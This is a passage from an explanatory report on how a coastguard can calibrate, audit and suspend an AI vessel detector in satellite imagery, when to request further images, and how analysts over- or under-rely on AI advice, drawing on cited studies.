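Suppose the coastguard acts on every detection scoring about 0.9, whatever the viewing angle, and limits errors to 10% overall. According to the model card, 7% of these detections are wrong in near-vertical images and 30% are wrong in very oblique ones. If 900 of 1,000 detections come from near-vertical images and the other 100 from very oblique ones, 63 of the near-vertical detections and 30 of the oblique ones will be wrong. The overall error rate is 9.3%, which is within the limit even though 30% of the oblique detections are wrong.

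If the satellite's schedule changes and 400 of the 1,000 detections come from oblique images, the overall error rate rises to 16.2%.

Sandireddy's fire and smoke detectors also did better on some kinds of images than others. With a 5% limit on misses, they found more than 99% of images showing both fire and smoke, but only about 92% and 91% of those showing smoke alone. Smoke without visible flames is often the earliest sign of a fire, so the average miss rate obscured a weakness on the images that matter most for early warning.

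*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* compares a single cut-off for all weather with a separate cut-off for each kind, using a detector of objects in road scenes and a 20% limit on misses. With the single cut-off, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate cut-offs kept misses to about 19% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second collection, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night with a cut-off chosen using clear-day images. Separate cut-offs brought night-time misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

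Using separate cut-offs also requires knowing which band each image belongs to. A coastguard always knows the viewing angle, but the road system could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone.

Rare bands also have few labelled images. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, warn that when a group is too small, a separate guarantee for it becomes as uninformative as a flood map that marks everything as water. They propose one cut-off for all groups, with extra weight on errors in the rare ones. The limit still applies to an average across groups, so one group can exceed it if others do well. They also describe the method as highly conservative.

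Narrower bands can't solve the problem completely, because nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual input without making assumptions about the data (*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The duty officer can have a guarantee that holds for oblique images as a group, but it won't apply to the ​particular image on the screen.

### What voids a guarantee

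All these methods assume that the images in use resemble the labelled ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* explains that the limit in conformal risk control loosens as the two sets diverge, by an amount that is unknown in practice. Several ordinary events can break the assumption:

- A new region. After the flood model moved to a new place, Nisfer and colleagues tried to repair its cut-off with local labels. With ten local images, fewer than 1% of attempts both met the limit and avoided marking everything as flooded. With 20 images, 8% did, though the two figures cover different sets of floods. With 50, the repair worked in 24 of 30 attempts in Paraguay and in none in India or the United States.
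- A new sensor, or a change in how the supplier processes images. Either can change pixel size, contrast and noise, and with them the scores.
- A new type of object. A model that has never seen a floating solar farm still has to give it a score. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, tested software that separates ships from clutter in satellite images and flags images unlike its training data. A coastguard could send flagged detections straight to an analyst.
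- Decoys and concealment. Test errors happen by accident, whereas a poacher who learns that the model overlooks boats moored against rocks will moor there every time. A good decoy also resembles the training images, so a check for unfamiliar images may not catch it.
- A model update. Sandireddy's two detectors had trained on the same collection, yet at the same cut-off of 0.5 one missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images and the other 8.4%. The old cut-off is no guide to the new version's error rate.

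After an update, the coastguard can run the new model on its stored, labelled images and reset the cut-offs within a day. For a new region or sensor, it has to collect new labels, and until it has enough, it should apply its rule for untested bands.

### Auditing what nobody acted on

Such changes may happen unannounced, so the coastguard has to keep measuring errors while it uses the model. Its log of decisions already includes the model version and the image conditions, but to measure errors the log has to cover every detection, as well as images with no detections. *DarkVesselNet* also recommends recording the times of the data, which kinds of data were available and the thresholds. The coastguard should add the sensor, the region and what each object turned out to be.

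Patrols reveal false alarms because the crew arrives and finds, for example, a rock. As *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, a missed object leaves no trace while the system is running. To find misses, staff must check a random sample of the detections they left or dismissed, and another of the places where the model reported nothing. They might use sharper images or an aircraft for these checks. The table below uses invented figures for one year, with the sea divided into squares.

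| Group | Number | Checked | Vessels found | Estimated vessels in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat sent | 120 | 120 | 114 | 114 |
| Detection left or dismissed | 800 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Square with no detection | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 40 |

Someone who looked only at the patrols would see an error rate of 5% and no misses. With the audit, the coastguard estimates that there were 194 vessels and that it sent the boat to 59% of them. The estimate in the last row is better than none, but it is very uncertain, because two vessels in 500 squares are consistent with about 11 to 145 vessels in all 10,000.

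Patrol records alone can also make a worse rule look better. Suppose the coastguard raises its threshold and sends the boat only 80 times, finding 78 vessels. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the coastguard misses 36 more vessels.

The coastguard can check for misses more cheaply with AIS, without ordering anything. If a vessel is broadcasting its position inside an image and the model reports nothing there, the model has missed it. The same comparison lets the coastguard calculate recall for broadcasting vessels in each band. Recall for dark vessels may be lower because many are small, so the random audit is still necessary.

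Auditors should decide what an object is before they see the model's score, since a high score could sway them. They should also spread the sample across many passes.

### Triggers for tightening and suspension

If the coastguard waits until errors appear before deciding how many are too many, it will be tempted to explain them away. It should write the triggers down in advance, for each band. Suppose it expects 5% of its patrols to be needless and reviews them in batches of 20:

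| Needless patrols in 20 | Response | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if it has risen to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Raise the threshold and have an analyst check every detection in the band | 7.5% | 79% |
| 5 or more | Suspend patrols based on the model in that band | 0.3% | 37% |

The milder trigger will sometimes go off by chance. A model with a true error rate of 5% has a 38% chance of setting it off at least once in a year of six batches. This is acceptable because the response takes only analysts' time. A stricter trigger would cause fewer unnecessary reviews but take longer to detect a real decline. For uses where one error could injure someone, the coastguard should suspend the model after the first error and investigate.

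Misses need their own trigger for a review, or the coastguard will respond to every problem by raising the threshold. The coastguard could order a review when recall for broadcasting vessels in a band falls below an agreed figure, or when the audit of dismissed detections finds that more than an agreed share were vessels. If needless patrols and misses rise together, changing the threshold will not fix both, and the coastguard needs a better model or better images.

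The model should be suspended in the affected bands after events such as a model update, a new sensor, a move to a new region or the first confirmed decoy, even if no errors have appeared. A sudden change in the number of detections per image is also a reason to investigate, although the cause may only be the start of the fishing season.

During a suspension, the coastguard should not act on the model's output alone, but detections should still go to an analyst, because switching the model off would replace false alarms with misses. The written rule should also state the conditions for ending a suspension. For a 5% limit, the coastguard might require 124 new, independent detections from that band with no more than two errors. Old detections can't count, since they come from before whatever went wrong.

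## Deciding when to request another image

An oblique image can mislead an analyst as well as the model, so the coastguard may prefer to request another image. This is worthwhile only if the new image could change the decision and is expected to save more than it costs.

### What another image is worth

The value of an image is the expected loss of the best choice available now, minus the expected loss of the best choice after seeing the image. Suppose a second image costs 5 units and gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for vessels and for other objects. For the oblique detection at 70%:

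1. Sending the boat at once has an expected loss of 18 (0.3 × 60).
2. If the officer waits and follows the second image, the boat makes a needless trip in 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.1), which adds 1.8.
3. The officer leaves a real vessel alone in 7% of cases (0.7 × 0.1), which adds 2.8.
4. With the 5 units for the image, the expected loss is 9.6.

For the near-vertical detection at 93%, sending the boat at once has an expected loss of 4.2. Acting on the result of a second image would reduce that to 4.14, a saving of 0.06 for a price of 5. The saving is tiny because a "no vessel" result would only lower the probability to just under 60%, where sending the boat and staying in port have almost the same expected loss. The image would have no value for a detection slightly above 93%, because the officer would send the boat whatever it showed, or for one below 14%, because the officer would always stay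 in port.

To find the range in which a request pays, let p be the probability that the detection is a vessel:

expected loss with a request = 5 + 6 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = 11 − 2p

Requesting another image has an expected loss of 11 − 2p. Sending the boat at once has an expected loss of 60 × (1 − p), which is higher when p is below 0.84. Leaving the detection alone has an expected loss of 40 × p, which is higher when p is above 0.26. The officer should therefore request an image when p is between 0.26 and 0.84.

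| Probability | Best loss without an image | Loss with an image | Value of image before its price | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 10.6 | 2.4 | Leave |
| 40% | 16.0 | 10.2 | 10.8 | Request |
| 60% | 24.0 | 9.8 | 19.2 | Request |
| 70% | 18.0 | 9.6 | 13.4 | Request |
| 80% | 12.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 | Request |
| 90% | 6.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | Send |
| 93% | 4.2 | 9.1 | 0.1 | Send |

The range is narrower than the 12.5% to 92% for a check that is always right, because the image itself can be wrong.

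### When the second image repeats the mistake

These figures assume that the model's errors on the two images are independent, but often they aren't. If a rock looks like a boat from the south, it will probably look like one in the next image from the south.

Suppose a second image from the same angle still confirms 90% of real vessels but clears only 40% of the false alarms. For the detection at 70%, needless trips now add 10.8 to the expected loss (0.3 × 0.6 × 60), missed vessels still add 2.8, and the image itself adds 5, for a total of 18.6. Sending the boat at once has an expected loss of 18, so it is now the better choice. Requesting the image would be better if it cleared more than about 43% of false alarms.

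An officer who treats a second image as independent evidence when it isn't becomes too confident. If the AI identifies a vessel in the second image, the officer would raise the probability of a vessel from 70% to 95%, when it should be 78%.

The coastguard can measure the clearing rate by re-imaging known false alarms from the same angle, but it needs a fair number of them. If the second image clears 8 of 20, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 61%, which is too wide to show whether such requests are worthwhile.

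Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, studied the same problem with a robotic wheelchair that looked for doors and signs indoors. Their software treats each new look as partly fresh evidence and partly a repeat. In the simpler of two versions, the fresh share grows with the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint and reaches 100% at 3 metres. If the coastguard's second image were half fresh, an answer of "vessel" would raise the probability from 70% about halfway to 95%.

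In simulations with two signs and two decoys, run 20 times per planner, a planner using the fuller version had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72. A rival planner that treated every look as independent had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.43, because it gave too much weight to looks from nearby positions. But the advantage was not consistent. With a single sign, the two planners scored about the same. With four doors, the rival had better precision than the simpler version (0.70 against 0.53) but worse recall (0.66 against 0.76). The planners also differed in other ways, so repeated error may not explain all of the gap.

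The ground around an object can also cause repeated errors, since a parked vehicle has the same background on every pass. Running a different model on the images may not help, because it may rely on the background too. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, was still correct 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. He also reports that location and ship size explain much of what models learn from Sentinel-1 images of ships, but he has not yet given figures.

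### Choosing the angle and the sensor

Several studies support taking the next image from a different direction. *Deep Models for Multi-View 3D Object Recognition* (2024), a review, reports that accuracy improves and becomes more stable as the number of views from different directions increases. *Pseudo-Zernike Based Multi-Pass Automatic Target Recognition From Multi-Channel SAR* (2014) found the same for radar in every case it analysed. How to choose the number of views remains an open question, according to the 2024 review.

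More views do not remove every error. In one of the radar tests, which combined three sensors, the software recognised one type of target in 561 of 716 trials and gave the same wrong answer in the other 155. When two types are that easy to confuse, the officer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a sharper photograph showing the feature that distinguishes them.

For photographs, the best angle to request is usually the one closest to vertical. For radar, it depends on how the developer trained the model. One of Shaya's networks, which trained only at a depression angle of 45 degrees, had these results:

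| Depression angle of the image | Off-nadir angle | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 75° | 47% |
| 30° | 60° | 72% |
| 45° | 45° | 89% |
| 60° | 30° | 42% |

The network performed worst on the image closest to vertical, so a collection manager who always ordered the steepest available view would have gotten poor results from it.

The collection manager should also check whether particular object types lack training images at certain angles. Shaya found that when only some vehicle types lacked training images at the test angle, accuracy for those types was 9% with a 45-degree gap between the training and test angles, 29% with a 30-degree gap, and 69% with a 15-degree gap. The three results come from different pairs of angles, so the size of the gap may not explain all of the difference. Even so, taking the next image 15 or 30 degrees closer to the training angle could help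 more than ordering several at the original angle.

A different type of sensor can avoid errors that a new angle would repeat. A patch of sunlit foam may look like a hull in a photograph but give a different radar echo. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources before making a high-confidence identification. The tests above did not pair photographs with radar images of the same ships, so the coastguard would have to measure how well the two work together. The table uses invented rates for the detection at 70%, with every image costing 5 units.

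| Second image | Real vessels confirmed | False alarms cleared | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the same angle | 90% | 40% | 18.6 |
| Near-vertical photograph | 90% | 90% | 9.6 |
| Radar image | 80% | 85% | 13.3 |

The near-vertical photograph is the best choice under a clear sky. If it comes back full of cloud, the officer has spent 5 units and learned nothing. Each percentage point in the chance of cloud adds 0.134 to the expected loss. Once that chance exceeds about 28%, the radar image is the better choice, since radar works day or night and in almost any weather (NGA, 2025). If radar is unavailable, the photograph is still worth ordering until the chance of cloud reaches about 63%.

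A later pass from the same angle can also help identify false alarms, because a whitecap will have gone and a rock will not have moved. But a vessel may also have left or be at anchor, so neither result is conclusive.

### Several images and Wald's test

When one image does not settle the matter, the officer needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s for quality control in factories. His sequential test updates a likelihood ratio, the measure behind the base-rate correction, after each result. Let α be the acceptable chance of accepting a false alarm, and β the acceptable chance of dismissing a real vessel:

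- Accept the detection when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α.
- Dismiss it when the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α).
- Otherwise, request another image.

If α and β are both 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. The ratio starts at 1. If the answer from each image is right 90% of the time, each "vessel" multiplies the ratio by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and each "no vessel" divides it by 9. One "vessel" raises the ratio only to 9, which is below the upper limit, but two in a row raise it to 81. One answer of each kind brings it back to 1. The officer therefore stops requesting images as soon as one answer is two ahead of the other.

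Suppose an AI chooses between two identifications and is right on 90% of images, with independent errors. Requesting images until one identification leads by two takes 2.4 images on average and gives the wrong answer 1.2% of the time. Always requesting three images and following the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates as the first method needs fewer observations on average.

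Wald's limits do not account for the price of an image or the probability before the first request. The coastguard can include both by starting from its calibrated probability and requesting images only while the probability stays in the request range. From 70%, one image moves the probability to either 95% or 21%, both outside the range. From 80%, an answer of "no vessel" moves it to 31%, which is within the range, so another image is worthwhile. The option of a second image makes the first slightly more valuable, so if the officer may order up to two, the range for making the first request widens to 21–87%.

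Velez and colleagues' robot also considered how far it would have to travel for each new view. In trials in a real office, a wrong decision carried a penalty equal to 16 metres of travel, and a right one earned a reward of the same size. The robot travelled 35 metres on average, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.80. When it instead ignored distance and kept looking until the software was 70% sure, it made no mistakes but travelled 103 metres. Under the researchers' scoring, correcting a wrong decision was worth 32 metres of travel, so the extra 68 metres would have been worthwhile only if they corrected about two wrong decisions per trial. Each method had only five trials.

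Repeated errors also undermine Wald's test. If each image clears only 40% of false alarms, each "vessel" answer multiplies the ratio by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and the officer would need eight in a row to reach 19. An officer who still multiplied by 9 would stop after two, believing the ratio was 81 when it was 2.25.

An officer who wants to launch may be tempted to keep requesting images until the AI labels one "vessel", and then report only that one. If errors are independent and each image has a 10% chance of mistaking a rock for a vessel, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five will do so. Wald's test guards against this because it counts every result. Under the same independence assumption, the ratio for a rock will reach 19 in at most 1 in 19 cases, however many images the officer requests. The coastguard should fix the limits before the first request and log every image. The log may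 also reveal when an officer who is reluctant to launch keeps requesting images until the vessel has gone.

### Delay and moving vessels

An accurate image may still be useless if it arrives late. If one real vessel in five leaves while the officer waits for the image, the coastguard misses those vessels, and the expected loss of requesting an image first rises from 9.6 to 14.6. If more than a third would leave, sending the boat at once is better.

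An image of empty sea is also harder to interpret after a delay, because the vessel may have left. A "no vessel" result would lower the probability that the detection was real from 70% to 21% if none of the vessels could have left, but only to 42% if one in five could have.

The satellite also has to point at the right place. Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, trained a model to predict the positions of vessels off the US East Coast from their AIS tracks. On test data, the prediction error was about 1.5 kilometres after one hour, 4.8 after three and 7.2 after six. An image centred on the predicted position would have to be about 3 kilometres across after one hour and 14 after six to include a vessel that far away in any direction.

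A dark vessel is harder to find because it has no recent AIS track. If it travels at 10 knots in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles after one hour and within 30 after three, so the search area grows ninefold between those times.

### Automatic tasking

"Tip and cue" is the usual name for using one source to direct another. A tip is an alert, such as a vessel straying from its expected course, and a cue is the request for an image that follows. Weissman and colleagues automated the whole sequence:

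1. The software compares each vessel's position with a forecast made up to an hour earlier, and issues a tip if they differ by more than 3 kilometres.
2. It gives the tip a priority, based on how unusual the movement is and how soon the forecast will become unreliable.
3. It turns the tip into a request whose value falls with time. With the rate they chose, a request loses half its value in about three and a half hours.
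4. It schedules the requests to obtain the greatest total value, allowing time for each satellite to turn from one target to the next.
5. Other models examine the images and can issue new tips.

Weissman and colleagues simulated one afternoon and evening with three satellites and 104 image requests. Four requests came from vessels and the rest were for areas chosen at random. The scheduler fit in 81 to 83 of them, depending on its settings. A real service would probably do worse, because the simulation set no limit on cloud or viewing angle. It accepted even completely clouded images, which would show no vessels.

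If a model mistakes a rock for a vessel, that detection can trigger a request for another image from the same angle, in which the model makes the same mistake. The software should record that both detections came from one model and choose a different angle or sensor for the follow-up.

Research on active object detection, in which a robot's or camera's software chooses its next view, addresses a similar problem. *A Goal-Oriented Approach for Active Object Detection with Exploration-Exploitation Balance* (2025) is a recent example. A satellite operator has fewer choices than a robot because the orbit determines which views are possible and when.

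### How agencies handle requests

A small coastguard usually orders from a commercial supplier and pays the listed price. In a national system, requesting an image means giving up whatever the satellite would otherwise have photographed. If there is room for only one request, a detection at 60% should take precedence over one at 80%, because another image is worth 19.2 units for the first and 7.6 for the second.

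NGA calls its process for ranking requests "informed collection orchestration". Defense Daily's *NGA Looks to Companies to Aid ‘Collection Orchestration’* describes this as carrying out imagery priorities amid competing demands from national leaders, combatant commands, intelligence agencies, the armed services and companies. Whitworth (2023) gives the fullest public account in *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*. He said staff direct satellites around the clock, weighing commanders' requirements, weather forecasts, orbits, maintenance and national priorities. They do not wait for instructions that would arrive too late, and much of the work happens while commanders sleep.

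This arrangement saves time, but the collection staff have to know in advance what commanders need. Whitworth said he received no complaints and that national and command priorities overlapped heavily. He said he could not release figures on the commands' requirements, so outsiders cannot check how often a command gets the image it wants.

Markham told Congress in March 2026 that a joint centre at NGA's headquarters now consolidates real-time imagery collection for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with Space Force personnel among the staff. NGA also met the combatant commands in autumn 2025 to simplify the collection process and identify gaps. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that the centre's staff check that the government is not paying twice before they buy or order anything. He also said that a simpler interface, tested in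 two exercises, had cut the time needed to create a request from 60 minutes to five. After the request is made, the satellite still has to reach the area and send the image down.

MITRE's *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets* (2024) argues that traditional collection management is increasingly obsolete for tracking large numbers of moving military targets. Each type of intelligence source has its own process, and requests cover fixed areas on a map. The coastguard would have the same difficulty if it had to order its photograph and radar image through separate offices, or if it requested an image of a fixed square of sea that the vessel had already left.

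The number of satellites is another reason to automate. The NRO, the US agency that builds and operates intelligence satellites, reports adding more than 200 in recent years and expects this growth to exceed what human operators can manage (NRO, 2026). It is applying AI to tasking, mission planning and onboard recognition. NGA plans a service that will continuously offer collection managers options based on the satellites' limits, standing needs and new events, which would leave the choice with a person.

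Requests are easier to rank if each one states the decision that depends on the image. The coastguard's request should also give the calibrated probability, the acceptable angles and sensors, and the time after which the image would be useless. If no image arrives by then, the officer has to decide without it. At a 70% probability, that means sending the boat, unless an analyst is free to check the detection.

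## How operators use accuracy figures in practice

The rules so far assume that a duty officer who reads "70%" will treat the detection as 70% likely to be a vessel. Experiments show that people adjust to accuracy figures, but often by the wrong amount, and that their decisions don't always improve when they adjust correctly.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following software more than its accuracy justifies, while under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting its output when the evidence favours accepting it. One bad outcome is not enough to show either.

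People who rely too heavily on the software may act on a wrong output, or do nothing because it raised no alert. For example, an analyst who looks only at the boxes a model has drawn will not find the vessels it missed.

Trusting automated identification too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence missiles, in which three people died. The automated identification system made errors, and crews followed an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the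 identification and shot the plane down.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, members of the public rather than trained operators, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the ten rounds, they then saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could change their answer.

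People changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. After AI advice, people with moderate knowledge of AI switched most often, at 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. People who got every practice round right switched less than those who got every one wrong.

Many participants could reasonably switch to the answer of a system described as tested, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how they described the system. Participants also never saw an accuracy figure, so the experiment shows how people respond to a claim of testing, not to a figure such as 93%.

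Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the survey group switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

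The cadets also did better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct against 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for this. Military training may explain the gap, but the surveys were three years apart, and cadets are not working imagery analysts.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to under-reliance than the other group. This rejection rate is probably too high, because the calculation seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If 702 people each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 trials in the calculation.

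The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still under test, but the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

### Stated accuracy and experience

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, gave accuracy figures for a model to laypeople recruited online. Participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

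In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same model predictions. The researchers told each person that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or gave them no figure. People who were told 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

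A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's results. When participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy they had originally read, 60% or 90%, no longer made a detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, feedback after the first half changed how often people followed the model in the second half, even though every group saw the same predictions in that half. A stated accuracy of 90% still had more influence than one of 50%.

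A model card can therefore shape an officer's first decisions, but the officer's own experience soon begins to influence them too. Learning from experience is sensible if there is enough of it. An analyst who checks five oblique detections, each with a 70% chance of being a vessel, has a 17% chance of finding that all five are vessels, and could then easily conclude that the model is almost always right.

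### Confidence for each case

An officer can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which detections to doubt. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether a separate figure for each case helps. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more, each time giving their own answer before seeing any information from the AI. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

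Workers who saw the AI's confidence figures relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally in every case. But the workers who saw the figures were no more accurate in their final answers. On their own, workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both did badly on the same cases, so workers did no better by relying on their own judgement when the AI's confidence was low.

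People can also lose accuracy by relying on the AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, which was better than before they saw it but far below what they would have scored by copying an AI with that accuracy. The study's statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants.

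### Trained radar analysts

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment most relevant to imagery, though it is also one of the smallest. The participants were 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. In half the sets, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition system had picked out, and the researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles was correct (the system's precision).

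| Stated precision | Targets marked without aid | Targets marked with aid | Distractors marked without aid | Distractors marked with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

The analysts acted on the accuracy figures, marking more targets and distractors with the 80% aid and fewer with the 33% aid. The aid changed how willing they were to call something a target, but it did not significantly change their ability to tell targets from distractors.

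Whether that is an improvement depends on the base rate and the loss from each kind of error. With the coastguard's losses of 60 for a false alarm and 40 for a miss, the change in the 80% row would reduce total losses only if more than about 52% of the objects were vessels. Setter and colleagues expected a separate confidence figure for each object to help more, because analysts would relax their standard only for the objects most likely to be targets, but they did not test this.

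### Why a human check is not independent

An analyst who checks a model's detection usually starts from the model's answer, so the check is not an independent second opinion. The box draws the analyst's eye to one object, and the label suggests what it is. Setter and colleagues describe a risk of "attentional tunnelling", in which analysts fail to scan objects that the software has not marked. Analysts who are shown only a small crop around the detection cannot scan the rest of the sea.

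A warning may not be enough to prevent this. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for objects using cues displayed in a headset. For one group of 28, the real object was absent in 17% of trials, and the cues led to a look-alike instead. The instructions warned this group that the cues might be unreliable and explained how to report a missing object. As the title indicates, the cues were still too compelling at times.

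The analyst and the model also work from the same image, so they can make the same mistake. Similarly, the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A good model's mistakes are also rare. In the coastguard's middle angle band, one detection in ten is a false alarm, so an analyst may confirm a long run of vessels before seeing a rock. The coastguard's audit found that missed vessels are rarer still, at one in every 250 squares without a detection. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more over-reliance on aids that were always highly accurate than on aids whose accuracy varied.

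Under time pressure, people spend less time checking the software's output and may rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, although those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. Extra duties have a similar effect on working analysts. Vice Admiral Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that NGA was asking the same analysts to keep up their existing work, record their observations in a structured form and label data to train models.

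The quality of the check affects the coastguard's rules. The cost calculations assumed that a check costs 5 units and is always right. If analysts confirmed 71% of vessels and passed 27.3% of false alarms, as in the 80% row above, checking an oblique detection at 70% would have an expected loss of 18.0 units:

5 + (60 × 0.273 × 0.3) + (40 × 0.29 × 0.7) = 18.0

Sending the boat at once also has an expected loss of 18, so the check would not reduce it. The Israeli analysts had a harder task, with many small vehicles in each image, so a coastguard analyst looking at one vessel should do better. But the coastguard won't know how much better until it tests its own analysts on objects whose identity it already knows.

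### Remedies and their limits

Asking analysts to judge an object before they see the model's label may help, but the aircraft, speed-dating and income experiments don't show that it works better than showing the label at once, because every participant answered first. Even after answering first, some of Kahn and colleagues' participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Judging an image before seeing the AI's label may even increase under-reliance on the AI. In the 2026 study, each one-point rise in people's confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they would accept conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Whether this helps or harms depends on whether their confidence is justified. For the coastguard, the main advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record of the analyst's view before the label can influence it.

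Even with the label hidden, an analyst who receives a crop knows that the model found something there, so that first judgement is not independent. The coastguard can remove this clue by mixing in crops of known rocks and of empty sea, which also lets it measure the analyst's error rate. Blind checks take time. Zhang and colleagues made workers wait 10 seconds before submitting each answer. Adding that delay to each of Skylight's 54,713 radar detections in one week would take 152 hours, so the coastguard should reserve blind checks for detections that might lead to a patrol.

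There is better evidence for showing accuracy for the conditions in the image. The radar analysts responded to a figure for each set of images, and Zhang and colleagues' workers responded to a figure for each case. Neither result means that people will see more in the image. To become more accurate as well as appropriately cautious, the analyst needs information that the model lacks, such as a chart of rocks, last week's image or the track of a vessel that has just stopped broadcasting. Extra information is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues told some workers the person's marital status, which the AI did not have, and this made no significant difference.

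Practice with feedback lets people learn where the software fails. In one experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants did ten practice tasks, recognising cities with help from an AI. The researchers told them whether the AI tended to be overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and whether each answer was correct. The coastguard would need more than ten examples to learn the difference between 70% and 93%. Its practice set should also include rough seas and oblique views in known proportions.

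Practice does not always solve the problem either. Workers in the income experiment had 20 practice cases with feedback and still did not beat the AI. Yin and colleagues' data suggest that people trust a model more after learning that it scored better than they did, unless it fell well short of its stated accuracy. A trainee who does badly on ten hard images could therefore end up trusting the model too much.

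These studies did not find that explaining the model's reasoning made people more accurate. Zhang and colleagues showed nine people a chart of how each fact had influenced the prediction and found no improvement in reliance or accuracy, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect. In the 2026 study, explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8% with explanations and 49.8% without.

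### NGA's training and its machine-generated label

NGA has a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) for people who build or use its imagery models. According to NGA, it held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to open the course to anyone in the wider US geospatial-intelligence community who codes or uses these models. Developers and users get different versions, and NGA asks everyone taking the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

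NGA's announcement doesn't describe the exercises. A useful course for operators would include practice on detections made in several conditions, because operators can't learn from a pledge how often a model fails in conditions such as snow.

NGA also labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label distinguishes between a machine analysing the image and a machine distributing the product. Software fills in these details automatically. Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defense secretary and the president assess the product and ask further questions. NGA would not release the template or its full wording.

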